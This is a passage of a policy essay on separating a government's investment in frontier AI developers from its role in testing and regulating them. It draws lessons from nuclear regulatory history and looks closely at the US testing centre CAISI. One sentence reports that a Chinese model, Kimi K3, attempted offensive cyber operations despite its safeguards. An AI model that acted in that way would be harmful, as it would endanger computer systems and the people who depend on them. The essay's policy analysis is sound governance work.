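*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an International AI Agency that would copy the IAEA's dual mandate. The agency would write safety standards, monitor compliance and eventually inspect data centres, while also spreading access to frontier models and helping poorer countries build skills and computing power. A separate agreement would allow exports of the most advanced chips only to states that meet its standards. Belfield expects this arrangement to grow in steps from cooperation among national testing institutes.

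Belfield answers three common criticisms of the plan. Some critics say that states don't agree on the danger, and he replies that testing will produce evidence. Others say that AI is software, which inspectors can't count like uranium. He replies that inspectors could monitor training instead, which depends on a supply chain where only one to three companies control many of the steps. Others say that the IAEA failed, and he cites its record of agreed standards and monitoring. He accepts that the plan would be much weaker if developers learned to train powerful models with far less computing, or across many scattered sites.

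The comparison also conflates two kinds of inspection. Belfield writes that the IAEA monitors the safety of power plants, but its compulsory inspections look for diverted nuclear material, and it reviews safety by invitation. An AI agency that judged whether models were safe would be doing a job that governments have refused to give the IAEA. Good and bad uses are also easier to tell apart in nuclear technology, because inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. No similar measurement exists for AI models, so an agency that distributed a model would also be distributing the capabilities it was supposed to restrain.

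Other proposals separate promotion from regulation. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify whether each country regulates its AI companies properly, and would not promote AI. Belfield notes that, like the international aviation body, it would inspect governments' regulatory systems more than individual companies. The same year, Lewis Ho and colleagues described separate bodies for scientific consensus, standards and compliance, wider access, and safety research. Some plans offer benefits without verification. In 2024 an advisory body to the United Nations recommended a fund and a training network for poorer countries, but no inspecting agency for the time being. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation that would concentrate on cooperation and development.

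Belfield's chip agreement suggests how to preserve the bargain without the dual mandate. Once inspectors certified a country, other states could sell it chips, much as members of the chemical weapons treaty trade with one another. But Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier models in a public-private partnership. The states with the most chips would then be developing the technology, deciding who could buy the hardware, and probably paying much of the inspectorate's budget.

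### Would shares or computing centres make a state slower to sign?

No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI model a country may train, so there is no direct evidence on whether governments with shares in developers would refuse to sign one. The nearest case is the European Union's AI Act. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France's public investment bank already had its stake in Mistral. Germany had a developer to protect, Aleph Alpha, but no comparable national shareholding, so promoting a company again seems to have mattered more than owning shares in it. All three governments accepted binding rules a few months later.

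Tobacco offers better evidence about equity stakes, since governments own cigarette makers and have negotiated a treaty to reduce smoking. Japan's finance ministry owns about a third of Japan Tobacco, and China's government owns the world's largest cigarette company. Both countries pushed for weaker wording in the 2003 tobacco control convention. Yet Japan joined in 2004 and China in 2005, while the United States, which owned no tobacco company, signed but never ratified it. China still has no national law against smoking in indoor public places, and Japan's 2018 law exempts many small bars. In these few countries, state ownership was more clearly associated with softer terms and slow compliance than with refusal to join.

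The test-ban story supports a narrower claim about AI. The AEC influenced policy mainly through its control of technical advice, and AI developers could gain similar control whether or not the government owned shares in them. American officials also feared a hostile rival with the same weapons, which was a much stronger motive to resist limits than the value of any AI stake governments have discussed so far. France and China, which were behind and wanted to catch up, refused the 1963 treaty. A government that pays for computing centres because its country is behind may resist a freeze for the same reason, while the leading country may welcome one.

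How much a public investment affects a state's willingness to sign a treaty also depends on what the treaty forbids. Suppose a government spends $20 billion on a computing centre, and half of the centre's value comes from training models above the treaty's limit. Signing would cost the government $10 billion. If the centre mostly runs existing models, which the treaty allows, the loss might be $2 billion. Ownership could make compliance easier, because a government that runs the centre can see what its chips are doing and order a halt. But it could restart training just as quickly, so other states would still want inspectors there.

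## How could a state that invests in frontier AI separate its two roles?

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the US government's main tester of AI models, has none of the usual protections of an independent regulator, so its recent history helps show what each protection is for. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until autumn 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency inside the Commerce Department, which also negotiated the government's stake in Intel.

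### A separate legal body

If the body that tests AI models moved out of the department that invests in AI, one secretary would no longer be able to settle conflicts between growth and safety in private. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, which no minister can direct, has refused to approve a reactor. By contrast, the American offshore oil and gas bureaus stayed under the same interior secretary after they were split, and a later secretary merged them again.

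In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would write the testing centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains that the bill would also order a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the Energy, Defense or State Department, because Commerce's main mission is economic growth. But Defense and Energy are investors too. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* counts 17 federal equity deals at Commerce, seven at Defense and two at Energy. Energy also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies and a poor record of overseeing its own nuclear sites.

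Moving the centre would achieve little if it kept all its present duties, because the new agency would then have a dual mandate from the start. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the government. Its duties also include testing models, opposing foreign regulation and helping to secure American dominance of international standards.

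It would also need powers, because nobody has a legal duty to act on CAISSI's findings. The centre seems to have tested one of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before Commerce restricted exports of both in 2026. Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence on the decision, which White House officials, the Treasury secretary and several business leaders argued over.

The separation between agencies can also weaken without any change in the law. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Two former officials said in November that White House staff had asked the centre to report to them informally, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Critics fear that White House officials could alter or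 tone down findings the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Their argument has some merit, given how little influence the centre had inside NIST.

### Leaders whom a minister cannot remove

Fixed terms and protection from dismissal let regulators deliver bad news without losing their jobs. The French nuclear commissioners had both when they ordered EDF to shut reactors for checks just before the winter of 2016. CAISI's directors have neither. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the commerce secretary that many people blamed Burns's removal on the administration's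 hostility to Anthropic.

American law now rules out the strongest protection for most regulators, a rule that the president can dismiss them only for cause. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three, overruling *Humphrey's Executor* and holding that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now do the same to members of dozens of similar commissions. In a separate ruling that day, the Court kept the protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history, which a new AI regulator would not share.

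Congress can still require Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members present, or more than a bare majority to act. Suppose an AI commission has five members, at most three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes to act. The minority then has a veto. But the president could dismiss the minority's members and leave their seats empty, so the commission would have too few members to act. If companies need its permission to release a model, every release would stop and the industry would press the president to fill the seats. If companies may release a model unless the commission objects, they could do so unchecked by the commission.

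Congress could also separate testing AI models from deciding on restrictions. The Court based its ruling on the commission's executive powers, such as issuing binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies. A board that only tested models and published the results would have none of these powers, so Congress would have a stronger case for protecting its members from dismissal, though the Court left the boundary undefined. An official whom the president could dismiss would still decide on restrictions, but the public would already have seen the test results. Britain doesn't have this constitutional problem, so Parliament could protect the head of its AI Security Institute from dismissal with an ordinary law.

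### Money that the promoter does not control

A department that wants an industry to grow can weaken a regulator by leaving it short of staff, without ever telling it to be lenient. The AEC's regulators were short of staff and fell far behind their caseload during the boom in reactor orders. CAISI has about $15 million this year, $10 million from Congress and $5 million from a federal loan. The Commerce Department put almost 600 times as much into Intel, though testing models costs far less than building chip factories. Britain offers a fairer comparison, and its institute has almost six times CAISI's money and more than three times its staff. The House bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, and a broader draft from one of the bill's supporters would have authorised $100 million.

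A levy on developers would make the tester less dependent on annual budget votes. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would have raised $10 million from OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, as much as Congress gives CAISI in a year. But the income would rise with sales, so the tester would gain from every successful release. Congress could avoid this by fixing the total each year and dividing it among the developers. Politicians could still apply pressure. In 1998, a senator threatened the NRC's budget even though the agency already collected fees.

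### Its own staff and computers, and a right to data

A regulator that cannot run its own tests has to trust evidence from the company or the promoter. The Senate committee gave the NRC a research office in 1974 for this reason. Funding probably affects AI testing. According to Transformer, the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by British testers and none found by CAISI, the American centre. CAISI may have found some that remain secret, because it does some of its work in classified settings.

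The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded laboratory that could compete with industry for staff and remain independent of commercial interests. But it would serve the Commerce Department's whole AI programme, so its testers would need protection from the department. They would also need computers that no developer controls, because if they rented them from a company whose models they test, they could lose access in a dispute. If they used a public computing centre, the law should guarantee their share of its time, because the department running it will want the chips for its own projects.

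This equipment is useless without access to the models. By May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to AI Law Wiki's *CAISI Agreements Expand to Google, Microsoft, xAI* (2026). A legal right of access would replace the present voluntary arrangement. It should also cover the companies' internal test results, because Boeing and TEPCO both had safety findings that their regulators did not see in time.

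The state's investment office may also have useful information, such as release plans and financial forecasts, and it should have to give the regulator anything that bears on safety. The regulator should not send information back, because a state fund that learned of a failed test before the public did could sell its shares before the price fell. This became a practical concern in November 2026, when Anthropic listed its shares on the stock exchange.

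A right to data could fail if companies wrote less down or decided for themselves what was relevant. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, suggests that companies receiving public support should deposit safety documents with a third party, in escrow. He proposes this mainly in case a company fails, but it would also make it harder to rewrite the records after an accident.

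### Publishing results and limiting job moves

A duty to publish would prevent a repeat of the AEC's silence about its emergency cooling tests. In June 2026 the administration told the centre to pause its public reports while officials carried out a new executive order on AI, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, called for the reports to resume in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). Khanna, a Democrat, complained in August that recent reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship.

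Some results still came out. In July the American and British testers reported that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In late November the centre's website also featured an assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. Two reports are too few to establish a pattern, but a tester inside a department that promotes the industry will probably find it easier to publish bad news about foreign competitors than about American companies.

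A full account of how to make a model attack a computer network would help attackers. The law could therefore let the regulator withhold the method but require it to publish its conclusion within a fixed number of days, as the 1974 Act did for abnormal events at reactors. Officials might still classify the conclusion, so a court or a committee of legislators should review what stays secret.

Limits on job moves would stop testers from going easy on a possible future employer. Japan's no-return rule is the model, and for AI it should cover the investment office and any company the state partly owns. A strict ban would leave few people to hire, since the centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI. Burns's removal also suggests that politicians can hold a past employer against someone. A paid waiting period of a year or two after leaving would deter fewer candidates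 than a ban. New testers could also sell their shares when they join.

No such rule prevents people from holding two roles at once. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI. This gives the institute influence that CAISI lacks, but it means that one of its leaders advises a government that wants the industry to grow.

### Holding shares without using them

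Kalash proposes putting the state's shares in a fund outside any ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI systems, and capping or suspending the fund's votes. This would stop officials from steering a company through shareholder votes. R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* describes how the French government spent about $1.3 billion in 2015 to raise its stake in Renault from 15% to almost 20%. The government then defeated a proposal to keep one vote per share, which let it keep its double votes. A fund without votes could not have done this. But officials can pressure a company without owning any of it, as Trump did when he called for Intel's chief executive to resign. Non-voting shares also lose as much value as voting shares when a regulator delays a model.

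An independent trustee would manage the fund without instructions from ministers. The American Action Forum names the Commerce and Treasury departments as possible holders of the shares. Commerce would be the worse choice of the two, because it tests models and controls their export. A trustee whose only duty is to earn a return has a reason to lobby against safety rules, so the law should limit its contact with the regulator to public comments.

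A government that held shares in every AI company would avoid favouring one developer, but it would gain more from a profitable industry than from hard competition within it. Appointing a different person to each company's board would not solve this, because they would all represent the same owner. Spreading the money across the whole economy would be better for competition and perhaps for safety.

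In the earlier example of a safety delay at OpenAI, a fund that owned 5% of that company alone would lose about $2.1 billion on balance, so it would oppose the delay even though the public would benefit overall. A fund that owned 5% of every company could also avoid up to $2.5 billion of the $50 billion in damage that the delay is expected to prevent elsewhere. It would gain enough to support the delay only if companies in the fund would otherwise bear at least 85% of that damage, and its accounts would not include deaths or ruined homes.

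A ban on relaxing rules in exchange for shares would address the risk that companies use equity to buy lenient treatment. Kalash observes that a small equity stake may cost a developer less than strict regulation or a competition case. He wants a strict rule that public ownership brings no waiver of safety, liability or competition law, and no preference in government contracts.

A state could also acquire shares without negotiating. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) proposes a tax that companies pay in shares, in proportion to the classes of share they have already issued. A general rule like this leaves little to bargain over, but the government would receive votes wherever existing shares carry them and would have to give those up separately. Or the state could buy shares on the open market. *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), a column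 hostile to Anthropic, puts the company's value when it listed at roughly $1.5 trillion. At that value, a 5% holding would cost about $75 billion.

Bargains can improve safety. In 1957 Senator Anderson attached three safety reforms to an insurance bill that the nuclear industry wanted. He did this openly and Congress voted on it, so a ban should target private deals between officials and companies. These are hard to prove, but disclosing the terms of every share deal and the meetings that led to it would help expose them.

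A fixed exit date would stop a temporary investment from becoming a permanent interest. The US Treasury sold its last General Motors shares about four years after the rescue, while Germany still owns part of Deutsche Telekom three decades after privatising it. Officials might be tempted to hold back bad news until the sale is over, but selling a small, equal amount every month would reduce that temptation. An exit date also means that the fund could pay a permanent dividend only by reinvesting the proceeds outside AI.

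A state also has to decide what to do if the company runs out of money. Kalash wants no automatic rescue and no guarantee of government contracts for an unviable company. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that OpenAI has cut the target for its latest fundraising from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion and delayed its stock market listing. It still raised money at a higher price than in March. A government that had told voters they owned part of such a company would find it harder to let it fail.

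### A small stake, a golden share and a state laboratory

A 5% non-voting stake mainly gives the state money, while a golden share mainly gives it control. R Street blurs this difference by using "golden share" for any partial stake that comes with political influence. Its Renault case, for example, involved ordinary shares with extra votes. US Steel is its better example of a true golden share, because the Trump administration used special rights to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Officials could use similar rights to block the release of a dangerous model, but also to protect jobs or influence a model's answers to users.

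A state-run laboratory would give the government full access to its models and remove the pressure from private shareholders. But the state would also judge the safety of its own work, as the AEC and later the Energy Department did at the nuclear weapons sites.

| Form of ownership | Main source of conflict | Controls it most needs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% non-voting stake | The fund loses money when a regulator delays a model | Independent trustee, diversified holdings, no private bargains over rules, gradual sale |
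| Golden share | Officials can use a safety power for political ends | Short list of permitted uses in law, published reasons, appeal to a court, expiry date |
| State-run laboratory | The government's own project, prestige and secrets are at stake | Outside regulator that can halt work, tests by its own staff, right of outsiders to sue |

The right to sue matters most for a state laboratory, because federal agencies rarely take one another to court, as the Tennessee Valley Authority's pollution case showed.

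### Should governments hold no shares at all?

R Street opposes even a small passive stake. It argues that government ownership brings stagnation and cronyism, and that control over an AI company would also give the government influence over the information people rely on. Its examples are three troubled European companies, though it admits that one of them, Airbus, became a successful competitor to Boeing. Cato Institute (2026) argues that the Sanders and Trump versions could turn AI policy into a means of state control. Michael Bloomberg, the media company founder, makes an argument closer to the AEC's history. He says a stake would turn Washington from a regulator into an investor looking for profit (Fortune, 2026).

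The American Action Forum adds that companies might start to choose AI tools for the supplier's connections to the White House instead of the quality of its product.

A ban on public shareholding is easier to check than a firewall, which needs constant upkeep. The US government has not managed to protect even a small testing centre, so it is reasonable to doubt that it could maintain a firewall around billions of dollars of shares. But a ban would leave the other conflicts in place. Germany owned no part of Wirecard, and the American government already has an interest in AI companies through taxes, defence contracts and its share of chip sales to China. Kalash thinks that purely private AI is already disappearing, and he cites reports that India may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, which has received public support.

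Whether a government creates a regulator before it buys shares may matter more than whether it ever buys them. A firewall between the two roles requires a regulator, and the United States has no agency with a general power to stop the release of an unsafe model. In an October interview, Trump said "I might" when *TIME* asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. If the government bought shares before it had a regulator, the first decision on that regulator's powers would affect the value of the government's own investment.

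### The case for keeping the roles together

The best argument for a single department is that very few people in government can judge a frontier model. An investment office needs these people to decide whether a company's technology works, and a regulator needs them to decide whether it is safe. A single department can also move quickly, testing a model and restricting its export within days. Some tests require secret information about weapons or computer attacks, and each extra agency adds to the number of people who know it.

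Britain provides the best evidence for this view. Its institute sits in the department that promotes AI, yet it has published findings that embarrassed the industry, and it works closely with the national cyber security agency. Its closeness to ministers probably gives it influence. Japan's old Nuclear Safety Commission was outside the industry ministry and was still too weak to challenge the utilities.

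The claim that ownership gives the state inside knowledge is weaker. The American government has no seat on Intel's board, and a non-voting fund would see little more than other investors do. Lower Saxony was represented on Volkswagen's supervisory board but did not expose the software that cheated diesel emissions tests. A state-run laboratory would know its own models well but would have little reason to publish their flaws.

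Most of these advantages come from keeping experts close to decision-makers, which does not require the same department to manage an investment portfolio. The Mythos decision also shows that a department with both experts and the power to act can still take little notice of the experts. A government that combines the roles for now could set an end to the arrangement in law, for example after five years or once the tester has 300 staff. That would avoid the open-ended wait that followed the Joint Committee staff's advice in 1957.

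### How far does the nuclear comparison reach?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that AI is software with many uses, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and people disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it provides concepts, gives examples of policies that failed and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Her selection of works probably favours that conclusion, since she looked for studies that used nuclear history to make recommendations.

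Several of the studies recommend a single outside body with a clear mandate, its own technical experts, and oversight from development through deployment. Hatz's summary of them contains little about the conflict between promoting and regulating, so the AEC's experience adds to this literature.

The most obvious difference between nuclear power and frontier AI is speed. The Michigan breeder's owners waited years between their construction permit and their operating licence, and even the NRC's recent fast review in Wyoming took about 18 months. A frontier model could be out of date before a review that long ended. An AI regulator would have to work inside the companies continuously, as the NRC's resident inspectors do at power plants, instead of waiting for a finished design. That is feasible because there are only a handful of frontier developers. Staffing would be harder than in 1974, when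 Congress could move hundreds of regulators from the AEC to a new agency. Most people who understand frontier models work for the developers, so separation in AI means building a regulator almost from nothing.

AI also has no settled safety standard. Nuclear regulators had numerical limits, such as the carbon limit for French reactor steel and the AEC's maximum fuel temperature. Some of the studies Hatz reviews propose that AI developers prove that the risk from their models stays below a threshold fixed in advance, but regulators have not agreed on thresholds or on how to measure the risk. Without a numerical limit, a regulator that favours the industry only has to be optimistic, as Commissioner Vance was in 1956, instead of having to break a visible rule. This makes separation more important for AI than it was for reactors, although a fully independent regulator would still have to guess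 at the risk.

The hardest difference to overcome is access. Researchers in Idaho could build a small model of a reactor core and test it themselves, but nobody outside the company can build a copy of an unreleased AI model. Testing after release may be too late, because if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and no regulator can recall them. A company that refused to show the AEC its reactor could not get a licence, while an American AI developer that turns CAISI away can still release its model. Until that changes, the companies will decide what a tester can test, even if it has its own budget, protected leaders and a separate building.
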